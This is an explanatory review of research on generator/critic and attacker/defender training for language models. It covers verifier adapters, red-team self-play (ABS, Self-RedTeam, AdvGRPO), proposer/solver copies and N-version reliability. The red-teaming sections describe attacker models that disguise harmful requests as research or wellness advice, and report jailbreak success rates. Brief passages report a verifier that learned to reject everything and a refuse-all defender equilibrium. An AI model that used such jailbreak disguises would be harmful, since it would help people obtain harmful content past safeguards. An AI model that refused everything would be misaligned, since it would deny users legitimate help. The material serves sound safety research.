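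Finding an error was not enough to fix it. When Oh and colleagues blanked out a single wrong digit and let the model fill it in again, the model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 87%. Even when they used the known solution to blank out every wrong cell, the model repaired only 6 of 77 failed puzzles. The rest of the canvas still supported the mistake. In the algebra example, if the 6 in −2x = 6 were blanked out but the canvas still ended with x = −3, the model would presumably write 6 again.

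Their method, DiVR, therefore regenerates whole blocks of text. Its verifier runs the generator's trunk with an extra adapter, averages the final vectors over the response, and passes the average to a small head:

$$h = f_{W + \Delta W_\phi}(s), \qquad v = \sigma\!\left(\mathrm{MLP}_\phi\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t\right)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the partly filled canvas, $L$ is the length of the canvas, $W$ is the frozen trunk, $\Delta W_\phi$ is the adapter, $\mathrm{MLP}_\phi$ is the two-layer head, and $\sigma$ maps the head's score $z$ to the range from 0 to 1. The adapter and head together have about 1% as many weights as the trunk. Switching off the adapter restores exactly the original generator.

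To train the verifier, Oh and colleagues had the generator answer each of 2,000 school maths questions four times. They labelled every stage of an answer by whether its final result was right. If a solution expands the bracket correctly and then drops a minus sign, the correct expansion is still labelled "wrong", so the verifier learns how an attempt is likely to end, not whether a particular line is valid. One term of the loss trains it to predict the label. Another compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and equals $\log(1 + e^{z_j - z_i})$ when the right answer scores $z_i$ and the wrong one $z_j$. This term is about 0.31 if the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, and about 1.31 if the scores are reversed.

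At test time, the generator writes a block of 32 tokens and the verifier scores the canvas. If the score is below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives to the block, and the program keeps the best-scoring version, which may be the original. This step can happen up to three times per problem.

DiVR raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from 35.3% to 43.4% on five maths and code benchmarks, using 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation as a single answer. Two search methods that rely on the generator to judge its own output used more computation but reached only 39.1% and 37.3%. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark that supplied the training questions, DiVR corrected 154 wrong answers and spoiled 20 right ones, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8%. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it gained only about one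 problem.

In another comparison on GSM8K, Oh and colleagues kept the regeneration procedure the same and changed only the score that guided it. They chose the best threshold for each score on separate development problems.

| Score that guides regeneration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 68.7 |
| The generator's probabilities for its own tokens | 72.2 |
| The generator, prompted to judge its own work | 67.9 |
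| A trained head on the frozen trunk | 74.2 |
| A trained head and adapter | 78.8 |

Prompting the generator to judge itself was slightly worse than not checking at all. The trained head used the same unchanged trunk and did better, which fits the Sudoku result, where the trunk contained the information but the prompt failed to bring it out. Giving the critic an adapter on the trunk gained another 4.6 points. When Oh and colleagues changed the random seed for training the verifier or for regenerating text, DiVR's score fell by a little over one point, so the adapter's advantage is probably real.

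This is good evidence that a critic needs few weights of its own, but weaker evidence against other arrangements. The prompted judge was not trained to judge, whereas the other two critics were trained on thousands of labelled answers. Oh and colleagues did not test a model trained in both roles, which might have closed much of the gap, or a fully separate verifier, which might have done better than any of these.

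A critic can also help a generator whose answers it was not trained on. The verifiers built for the fine-tuned model raised the average score of the original LLaDA-8B-Base from 29.3% to 38.0%. Training on the generator's own answers may help more. Oh and colleagues trained another copy of the base model with reinforcement learning, which left its GSM8K accuracy at about 62%. With a verifier trained on its own answers, this copy reached 76.2%, compared with 71.7% for the original model with the verifier built for the fine-tuned model. A critic would therefore probably benefit from fresh examples as its generator changes.

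The generator in DiVR doesn't train while the verifier learns, and the verifier gets no reward when the generator fails. It therefore doesn't show what separate adapters do for opposed roles, and evidence on that has to come from setups with an attacker and a defender.

### One adapter for the attacker and one for the defender

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) in response to Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They argue that the two roles' updates conflict because they change the same weights, so improving the defender can weaken the attacker. ABS freezes the base model, the "anchor", and gives each role its own adapter, which makes two policies.

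Each round works as in Self-RedTeam, with the same prompts and the same outside classifier, WildGuard, supplying the rewards. The attacker's adapter is active while the model rewrites a request, and the defender's while it answers. Each role's reward then updates only that role's adapter, so training the attacker affects what the defender learns only by changing the requests the defender sees. Separate adapters also allow separate training settings, and La Malfa and colleagues gave the defender a learning rate three times the attacker's.

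They make another theoretical criticism of Self-RedTeam, which has less to do with weights. A defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium if the attacker sends only requests for which no helpful reply would score higher than a refusal. A perfectly safe and helpful defender can be at equilibrium too, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a useful model. But ABS keeps the same game, so both equilibria remain. This criticism is therefore a reason to design the rewards carefully, but not to prefer adapters.

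La Malfa and colleagues trained ABS on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and compared them with Self-RedTeam versions of the same models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful response on three test sets, and the models' average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
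| 3B | Original | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 | 74.5 |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 | 67.1 |
| 3B | ABS | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 | 73.8 |
| 7B | Original | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 | 85.0 |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 | 81.8 |
| 7B | ABS | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 | 84.7 |
| 14B | Original | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 | 87.4 |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 | 87.8 |
| 14B | ABS | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 | 87.4 |

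ABS has a large advantage over Self-RedTeam at 3B, where it did better on all seven of the paper's measures of how models handle harmful requests. At 7B, it did better on three and worse on three, with one tie. At 14B, it did better on two and worse on five. ABS still improved on the original 14B model in most respects, but full fine-tuning of one shared model generally produced larger improvements.

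The results on harmless requests also show no clear difference between the methods. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests worded to look harmful, the 3B model answered 95.2% after ABS and 93.2% after Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues say that ABS improved on the original 7B model's 91.2%, and one of their tables lists 91.5% for ABS. But their main results table lists 88.4%, slightly below the 88.8% for Self-RedTeam.

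The attackers differed more than the defenders. La Malfa and colleagues had each attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether the responses gave substantive harmful help. Against the original 3B model, the ABS attacker succeeded 35% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 18%. At 7B, the rates were 24% and 9%. ABS attackers succeeded against Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B, while Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded against ABS defenders 6% of the time at both sizes.

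With 100 requests per test, these gaps are about two and a half to three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Swapping sides in the cross-play changes the attacker as well as the defender, so the results don't establish La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that Self-RedTeam's defenders are much more permissive. In the tests against the original models, which hold the defender fixed, ABS attackers are still two to three times as successful. This attacker advantage could account for most of the difference in the cross-play.

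It is less clear what the ABS attackers learned. Their attacks used more varied wording. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a set of texts repeats the same phrases, fell from 0.785 to 0.714 at 3B, from 0.670 to 0.646 at 7B and from 0.547 to 0.500 at 14B. The attacks were also much longer at 3B, averaging 233 tokens instead of 59, and at 7B, averaging 251 instead of 90. But their meaning was no more varied overall. The average similarity between attacks was lower than Self-RedTeam's at 7B, higher at 3B and about the same at 14B. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the attackers' success mainly to the length and variety of the wording. Their examples suggest that the longer attacks disguised the same kinds of request more thoroughly, for instance as research or wellness advice.

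Part of the gap at 3B has a simpler cause. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts, the Self-RedTeam attacker often produced instructions such as "make the prompt more detailed" instead of an attack. The ABS attacker made this kind of mistake less often. At 7B, both attackers usually wrote coherent requests, so such mistakes explain less of the gap there.

Adapter training was also fragile. With rank 32, the 7B model still worked normally after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. It answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and all its responses to WildJailbreak's harmful requests counted as harmful. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse as a long string of exclamation marks. The 7B results in the table come from a rank-16 run. At 3B, however, rank 32 worked better, reducing harmful responses on DAN to 32.0%. Rank 16 reached only 52.0% after the same number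 of steps, not far below Self-RedTeam's 60.3%. The size of the advantage therefore depends a good deal on the settings. If La Malfa and colleagues chose those settings using the same benchmarks, the headline results also somewhat overstate ABS's advantage.

### Was it the separation or the freezing?

ABS gives each role its own weights and trains small adapters on a frozen base, whereas Self-RedTeam shares weights between the roles and trains the whole model. Either difference could have produced the gains. Separating their effects would require training all four combinations on the same data with the same rewards.

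| | Both roles change the same weights | Each role changes its own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the whole model | Self-RedTeam | Two full models |
| Training adapters on a frozen base | One adapter for both roles | ABS |

La Malfa and colleagues did not train a version with one adapter shared by both roles. If that version performed as well as ABS, the improvement probably came from freezing the base, whereas if it performed like Self-RedTeam, the improvement came from giving each role its own adapter. For a fair test, the shared adapter should have twice the rank of each separate one, so that both versions train the same number of weights.

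The reasoning scores suggest that freezing the shared weights explains much of ABS's advantage at 3B. Self-RedTeam lost more than seven points on average and fell from 69.9% to 50.3% on a test of common sense, while ABS lost less than one point overall. The fully trained model had become worse at many things, and its attacker's failure to write an attack may be another symptom. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did no damage to reasoning, and ABS had no general advantage in safety. This pattern is consistent with adapters mainly protecting small models from forgetting. But a small model may also have less room for two opposed skills in the same weights, so separating the roles could also matter most at 3B. In RARO, Cai and colleagues found that whole-model training worked about as well with one network as with two, which gives no sign of a large benefit from separation, though the roles and task were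 different.

The 7B attackers are the best evidence for separation. The ABS attacker was more than twice as successful against the original model as Self-RedTeam's attacker. Forgetting doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam lost only about three points of reasoning at that size and its attacker wrote coherent requests. However, the purpose of a stronger attacker is to produce a safer defender, and the ABS attacker didn't clearly do that.

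*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains an attacker and a defender through separate LoRA adapters, updating them in turns. With a Qwen2.5-7B model on each side, the trained defender gave harmful responses to 31.7% of WildJailbreak requests and 8.1% of HarmBench requests. The paper quotes corresponding figures of 41.1% and 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, and 8.5% and 4.7% for AdvGame, which trains two separate models. But AdvGame's defender refused more harmless requests. It answered 81.2% of those in XSTest, compared with 95.6% for AdvGRPO's defender.

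On these numbers, separate adapters look safer than one shared model and less safe than two separate models. But the methods also differ in their algorithms and reward sources, and AdvGRPO trains its attacker alone before the two roles train against each other. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested removing parts of their training recipe, including the attacker's initial training, but they did not try a shared adapter either.

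Their figures also raise a question about the baseline for ABS. They quote 41.1% for the 7B Self-RedTeam model on WildJailbreak, far below the 72.6% that La Malfa and colleagues measured, although the two papers' figures for the original model are close, at 85.9% and 89.7%. The groups may have used different checkpoints or evaluation settings. If the lower figure is more accurate, Self-RedTeam was much safer than ABS on this test. The 3-point gap between ABS and Self-RedTeam at 7B means little in any case, because the WildJailbreak figure had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three runs of Bullwinkel and colleagues' full method that differed only in their random seeds.

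Separate adapters didn't guarantee a varied attacker, either. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow range of disguises as training went on, and two techniques meant to keep its output varied didn't fix this. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the narrowing to GRPO, which ABS doesn't use.

They did find that a stronger attacker can produce a safer defender. When they trained the same 7B defender against a 14B attacker, harmful responses fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench. Two adapters on one trunk can't reproduce this set-up, because both roles run on a base of the same size. The same restriction applies to ELECTRA, whose discriminator learned best from a generator smaller than itself.

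## The case for separate models

Two adapters on one trunk tie both roles to a single base model. With two full models, a developer can choose each role's base, size and training schedule separately. Some developers want this so that each role can specialise. Two copies of one base are enough for that, because training can make them diverge. Others want a critic that doesn't repeat the generator's mistakes. Copies look less promising for this purpose because they inherit the same pretraining and probably the same gaps, which is a reason to use a critic from a different model family.

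### Separate copies, so that each role can specialise

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a very large benefit from separate copies. The method trains small language models to use tools, for example to turn a request to book a flight into a correctly formatted call to a booking program. One copy of the model invents practice tasks and the other solves them. Acikgoz and colleagues call the first copy a generator, but it acts as a proposer.

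One round of training goes as follows.

1. The proposer trains for 50 steps while the solver stays fixed. For each task, the proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call.
2. The proposer then stays fixed and writes 10,000 new tasks. A filter removes near-duplicates and tasks whose stated answer the solver doesn't reproduce consistently, and selects 2,000 of the rest.
3. The solver trains on these tasks for 50 steps, starting with the easy ones.

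Part of the proposer's reward depends on task difficulty. The solver attempts each task eight times, and the proposer gets the full difficulty reward of 1 if between 25% and 75% of the attempts succeed. Outside that band the reward is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the band and $\sigma$ is 0.12. The proposer gets 0.58 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.11 for one that the solver always gets right. It gets nothing for a task that the solver never gets right, because such tasks are often impossible or badly written.

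After three rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five tool-use benchmarks had risen from 24.9% to 47.8%. The best of four versions trained on existing tool-use datasets reached 46.1%. The solver reached 41.7% when the proposer was left untrained and 30.4% when both roles used the same weights.

Acikgoz and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result with shared weights. They accept that one set of weights can play both sides in Go or poker, where the two players do similar things, but in tool use the proposer has to explore an almost unlimited range of requests, while the solver has to get every detail of a call exactly right. They also think that the two roles' gradients conflict, so the model keeps forgetting what it learned in each role. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure the gradients or the forgetting.

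The paper also doesn't describe how the shared version was trained, or whether its settings were tuned. This matters because the normal version trains each role in long blocks. If the shared version kept that schedule, 50 steps of training on writing tasks would have moved the shared weights away from solving them before the next block of solver training. RARO, by contrast, puts rollouts from both roles into every batch. A fair test of sharing would at least try mixed batches and search again for the best learning rate.

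Training the proposer improved the solver's score by six points when each had its own weights. But the version with shared weights scored 11 points lower than the one with an untrained proposer. So the proposer's training probably harmed the solver when they shared weights, although a better training schedule might have prevented this.

A gap of 17 points is also unlikely to be noise. Acikgoz and colleagues don't give error bars, but they say preliminary repeats varied little. However, the comparison covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models gained much less from the full method (only 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct), so separate weights could help them much less too.

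### PasoDoble: a smaller gap

PasoDoble is a similar method for maths, and its developers also tested a shared version. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, start a proposer and a solver from the same base model. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question with an answer. The solver attempts the question six times and earns 1 whenever it matches the proposer's answer. If $p$ is the share of attempts that match, the proposer earns

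$$1.1 - p + 0.2\,v$$

where $v$ measures how much the question differs from recent ones. If $p$ is 0.2 or less, the proposer earns nothing, because its own answer is probably wrong. It also earns nothing for a question that is too similar to recent ones. Leaving out the bonus for variety, a question that the solver gets right twice in six attempts earns 0.77 and one that it gets right five times earns 0.27. So the two roles are opposed until the questions become very hard. In the standard version, both models update together.

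The method improved the average score on six maths benchmarks from 26.8% to 38.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 35.3% to 51.2% for Qwen3-4B. It barely improved the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which went from 11.7% to 12.1%.

Zhang and colleagues tested sharing by training a single Qwen3-1.7B jointly on both roles' objectives. The two methods' results follow the same order, but the benchmarks differ, so results are only comparable within a column.

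| Version | Tool-R0, 1.5B model (%) | PasoDoble, 1.7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Separate copies, both trained | 47.8 | 38.3 |
| Separate copies, only the solver trained | 41.7 | 36.1 |
| One set of weights for both roles | 30.4 | 35.1 |

Sharing weights lowered PasoDoble's score by about three points and Tool-R0's by 17. PasoDoble's rewards are more directly opposed, because Tool-R0's proposer loses reward when the solver fails too often, so opposed rewards don't explain the size of Tool-R0's drop. The difference between the two jobs or the training schedule may explain it.

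Even the three-point gap is uncertain. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues taught the models the required output format, and the shared model was then about two points ahead. This makes the separate copies' later gain of 13.6 points look more impressive next to the shared model's 8.4. However, after about 120 steps, the separate solver's score on MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, fluctuated between 61% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues used its best score, 66.7%, in the main comparison. The shared model's 61.4% falls within that range, so part of the gap may depend on which checkpoint they chose. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, the two versions were almost equal, at 83.1% and 83.0%.

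The copies did become different. In another variant of PasoDoble, which trained the two roles in alternating blocks, the solver averaged 39.6% on the maths benchmarks after training, while the proposer averaged 27.8% on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the proposer had learned to rely on the passages for its answers. It had also never practised the solver's answer format, which they blame for a similar shortfall in a proposer trained without passages. The gap therefore shows some specialisation, but it is probably larger than the difference in mathematical ability.

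### RL Tango: a generator and a verifier

*RL Tango* is closer to the main question because its second model checks solutions. The paper uses a general model as the verifier's base. This model is weaker at maths than the generator's base, but it was chosen because it can read longer inputs and the verifier needs to read both the problem and the solution. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps, then updates once for every three generator updates.

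The generator averaged 37.0% on five competition-level maths benchmarks when trained with GRPO and no verifier, and 46.1% when trained with the verifier. Some individual gains rest on very few problems. On AIME 2025, an increase from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers out of 30. The verifier also became better at finding errors in solutions, scoring 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training.

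Separate networks still needed careful reward design. Early in training, most of the generator's solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. The developers fixed this by weighting right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If wrong solutions outnumber right ones nine to one, a right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one.

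RL Tango doesn't test a version with shared weights. It compares its method with training that uses no verifier and with training that uses other kinds of verifier. These comparisons are good evidence that two models can improve together, but they don't show whether one model in both roles would have done as well. The shared models in RARO and $\text{RL}^V$ suggest that this is at least possible.

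### A critic from a different family

Separate copies of a model can learn different jobs, but they start with the same knowledge. Zhang and colleagues saw this as a problem for PasoDoble, where the proposer has to supply correct answers to questions that are hard for the solver. They thought this unrealistic if both start from the same model, so they gave the proposer passages to draw on. Without the passages, the 4-billion-parameter solver's score fell from 51.2% to 46.2%. The two smallest models did slightly better without them, perhaps because they couldn't make good use of the material.

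Tool-R0 may have reached a similar limit. Its smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds. Acikgoz and colleagues suspect that the two copies had exhausted the knowledge in their shared base model, and suggest using a stronger outside model to diagnose the remaining failures.

Copies can also agree on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues compared some of the PasoDoble proposer's answers with GPT-5 mini's. When all six of the solver's attempts matched the proposer's answer, GPT-5 mini gave a different answer about 10% of the time. GPT-5 mini may have been wrong in some of these cases, and some questions may have been ambiguous. In the rest, the solver repeated the proposer's mistake in all six attempts, so checking one copy against the other would not have caught it.

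A critic from another family might catch some of these mistakes. The argument for this comes from reliability engineering. If two checks fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure rates:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails})$$

Suppose a generator gets 10% of problems wrong and a critic accepts 20% of wrong answers. The shared-failure rate is then 2%. A second critic that also accepts 20% of wrong answers, independently of the first, would reduce it to 0.4%. A few mediocre checks could make a system very reliable if their failures are independent.

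This reasoning works well for hardware that wears out. Two identical pumps seldom break at the same moment, so a spare is valuable. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, an early study of the subject, points out that the same conclusion doesn't follow immediately for software, whose failures come from faults in the design. If a program has a bug, a second copy has it too. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming in 1978, in which several teams write their own programs from one specification and a voter compares the outputs and takes the majority. It was expensive, and interest was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again because language models make extra versions cheap.

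Models from different families are more like programs written by different teams than like two copies of one program, which is what two copies of one model resemble, at least before training changes them. The case for using a different family therefore depends partly on whether different teams make different mistakes.

### Do independent programmers make independent mistakes?

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions from the same specification. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle's blog post about the experiment.

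The individual versions were extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in the experiment's million tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they tested. According to Ganssle, many of the versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input.

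Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. This limits the result, because several versions can still be more reliable than one even if their failures overlap. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

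Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already developed a model of how programs written separately could fail together. The key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. Two versions chosen independently both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

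$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big)$$

Simple multiplication gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programmers who never communicate will produce versions that fail together more often than multiplication implies, because they all struggle with the same inputs.

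Suppose a tenth of the equations in a set have a minus sign in front of a bracket, and a typical solver gets 40% of these wrong but only 2% of the others. The average error rate is 5.8%. Two such solvers will both be wrong on about 1.6% of the equations ($0.1 \times 0.4^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2$), which is nearly five times the 0.34% given by squaring the average error rate. The solvers have no contact and nothing in common except that both find these minus signs difficult.

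Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition under which several versions are better than one. A majority vote of three solvers shows why this condition matters. On the easy equations, voting reduces the error rate from 2% to about 0.1%. On the hard ones, it only reduces the rate from 40% to 35%. If solvers got 60% of the hard equations wrong, voting would raise the error rate to 65%, because the majority would usually be wrong.

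### From voters to critics

The same reasoning applies to a generator and its critic, with a small change because the two have different jobs. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the generator gets problem $x$ wrong, and $m(x)$ the probability that the critic accepts a wrong answer to it. If chance is all that links the two on any given problem, the shared-failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,m(X)] = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[m(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(X), m(X)\big)$$

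The covariance is positive if the problems the generator gets wrong are also hard to check. Suppose the critic accepts half of the wrong answers to equations with a minus sign before a bracket, and a tenth of the wrong answers to the others. Its average miss rate over all equations is then 14%. Multiplying this by the generator's 5.8% error rate gives a shared-failure rate of 0.8%, but the true rate is 2.2%.

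Using a critic from a different model family could reduce the covariance by removing the weaknesses that copies inherit from a common base. It wouldn't help with problems that are hard for every model. The covariance could even be negative if the critic is strongest where the generator is weakest. That would be better than independence, but a developer can't assume it just because the two models have different names.

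A developer can avoid the mistake in the example by measuring the critic's miss rate on the generator's actual errors. The critic misses 38% of these, and 38% of 5.8% gives the correct figure of 2.2%. A miss rate from a general test of critics could be much too low if this generator fails on problems that are unusually hard to check.

Shared failures are easier to measure in language models than in safety-critical software, because language models fail much more often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because there would be too few joint failures to count. With language models, a developer could use about 2,000 problems with known answers to estimate a shared-failure rate of 2% with a standard error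 of about 0.3 percentage points.

The comparison with independent programmers may also be too generous to language models. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no access to each other's output. A critic reads the generator's solution, and a fluent argument might lead it to accept a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. Different model families probably also share much of their training text. Finding out whether their errors overlap less than those of copies of one model requires direct measurement.

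### A separate critic can be a worse one

An independent critic is useful only if it is also competent. RL Tango's developers list the ProcessBench scores of several models that they didn't train as critics. The score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on correct ones, and is high only if both are high. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 32.6, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 5.1, so it must have misjudged nearly all the solutions of one kind. A developer with a Qwen generator who switched to this Llama critic for independence would probably catch fewer mistakes.

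Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 52.7, so the problem isn't the Llama family as such. But a larger critic takes more compute to run, and a fair comparison between families should use critics of equal ability. Otherwise a strong critic from another family may make independence look useful when an equally strong critic from the same family would have done just as well.

A poor critic can also be worse than none, even when it has its own weights. RL Tango shows this in a small experiment where the model had to join the last letters of several words. The generator and verifier were separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the verifier was inaccurate and stayed fixed, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than a generator trained without a verifier.

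Training can improve a weak critic, as it did in the full version of RL Tango, so a low score before training needn't rule a model out. But training may also make the two models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If every version has to pass the same tests, the remaining faults will tend to be those the tests miss. A generator and critic trained on the same problems could likewise end up with the same gaps, even if they came from different model families.

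## Do opposed roles interfere in shared weights?

When a generator and a critic share weights, training one directly changes the other. This could transfer useful skills between the roles or do damage, and the conditions for each outcome can be derived mathematically.

### Why opposed rewards don't cancel out

Suppose the generator gets a reward $r$ and the critic gets $-r$. Let $V(\alpha, \beta)$ be the generator's expected reward when it has weights $\alpha$ and the critic has weights $\beta$. Training the generator should raise $V$, and training the critic should lower it. In a shared model, both roles have the same weights $\theta$, so the two objectives are $V(\theta, \theta)$ and $-V(\theta, \theta)$. These sum to zero for every $\theta$, so there is no joint objective to improve.

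The weights still move because each role's policy gradient treats the other role's behaviour as fixed. The generator's update changes the probability of the generator's own tokens and takes the critic's verdicts as given. The critic's update does the reverse. The two gradients are

$$g = \left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=\beta=\theta}, \qquad c = -\left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial \beta}\right|_{\alpha=\beta=\theta}$$

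and the combined update, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g + c)$$

Since $g$ and $c$ are derivatives with respect to different arguments of $V$, they don't have to cancel.

For example, suppose the weights are a single number measuring how carefully the model handles minus signs. A careful generator makes fewer mistakes and a careful critic catches more of them, so let $V = \alpha - \beta$. Then $g = 1$ and $c = 1$, so both roles push the shared number up. The model becomes more careful at every step, even though the generator's expected reward stays at zero.

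Now suppose the number measures willingness to write harmful text, and the two roles are an attacker and a defender. The attacker does better when either of them is more willing, so its reward is $\alpha + \beta$. The attacker's gradient is +1 and the defender's is −1, so they cancel and the shared model doesn't move. With separate weights, the attacker would become more willing and the defender less.

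### When a step for one role hurts the other

Suppose that only the critic trains, so the shared weights move by $\eta c$. For a small step, the generator's expected reward changes by

$$\eta\,(g \cdot c - |c|^2)$$

The term $-|c|^2$ reflects the critic getting better at its job, which would lower the generator's reward even if the two had separate weights. Only the inner product $g \cdot c$ comes from sharing weights. The critic's step makes the generator better at its own job if this product is positive and worse if it is negative, and the negative case is interference. The generator's reward can therefore fall without interference. To show interference, the generator has to do worse against a fixed critic or on problems with known answers.

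When both roles train, the generator's own skill changes by

$$\eta\,(|g|^2 + g \cdot c) = \eta\,|g|^2\,(1 + \rho k)$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and $k = |c|/|g|$ is the ratio of their lengths. With gradients of equal length, a cosine of −0.1 costs the generator 10% of its progress. If the critic's gradient is nine times as long, the same cosine costs 90%. So a small conflict in direction can matter a great deal if one role dominates the update.

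### What role prompts change

Role prompts can keep this inner product small even when every weight is shared. Take one layer, which multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix. The gradient for a single token is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the change that training wants in the layer's output. The inner product of a generator token's gradient with a critic token's gradient is

$$\langle \delta_g x_g^\top,\ \delta_c x_c^\top \rangle = (\delta_g \cdot \delta_c)(x_g \cdot x_c)$$

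The gradients overlap only if both the inputs and the desired changes overlap. If the inputs have a cosine of 0.5 and the desired changes have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of 0.05.

In the algebra example, the generator is told to solve the equation and writes "−2x = −6", and the critic is told to check it and writes "the subtraction is wrong". Both inputs contain the same equation, so they may be quite similar. But the outputs must use different words, so the desired changes may have little in common. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

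Conflict is more likely when both roles write similar text in similar contexts, and training rewards that text in one role but penalises it in the other. Attackers and defenders nearly meet these conditions. By contrast, a critic that redoes the generator's algebra writes text that resembles a good solution, so rewarding that text could also help the generator.

### How far apart the gradients are in practice

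In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured each role's gradient in several shared LoRA adapters. The roles cooperate, since each earns 1 if the system's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the evaluator loop, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. In the voting system, three voters answer independently and an aggregator uses their answers to produce the final one.

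Two of the published measurements make it possible to work out the angle between the roles' gradients. One is a role's share of the total gradient length, counting each role's gradient separately. The other is its projection, meaning the part of the combined gradient that the role accounts for once any cancellation is taken into account. If a role's share is $a$ and the other's is $b = 1 - a$, its projection is

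$$p = \frac{a^2 + \rho ab}{a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho ab}$$

If the gradients are perpendicular, $\rho = 0$ and the projection is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$. The table compares this prediction with the values reported for the evaluator or aggregator. The ranges cover several points in training.

| Shared adapter | Share of gradient length (%) | Projection if perpendicular (%) | Reported projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
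| Evaluator loop, maths, 1.7B | 79.1–94.5 | 93.5–99.7 | 92.9–99.5 |
| Evaluator loop, code, 0.6B | 52.0–62.0 | 54.0–72.7 | 54.0–72.7 |
| Voting, maths, 0.6B | 54.2–78.2 | 58.3–92.8 | 58.3–92.2 |
| Voting, maths, 1.7B | 76.4–90.3 | 91.3–98.9 | 91.5–99.1 |
| Voting, maths, 4B | 90.9–96.4 | 99.0–99.9 | 99.0–99.9 |
| Voting, code, 1.7B | 14.6–33.3 | 2.8–20.0 | 2.9–18.2 |

The match is very close. If the ends of the two ranges come from the same points in training, the cosines lie between about −0.07 and +0.03, though rounding alone could put some of them off by about 0.02.

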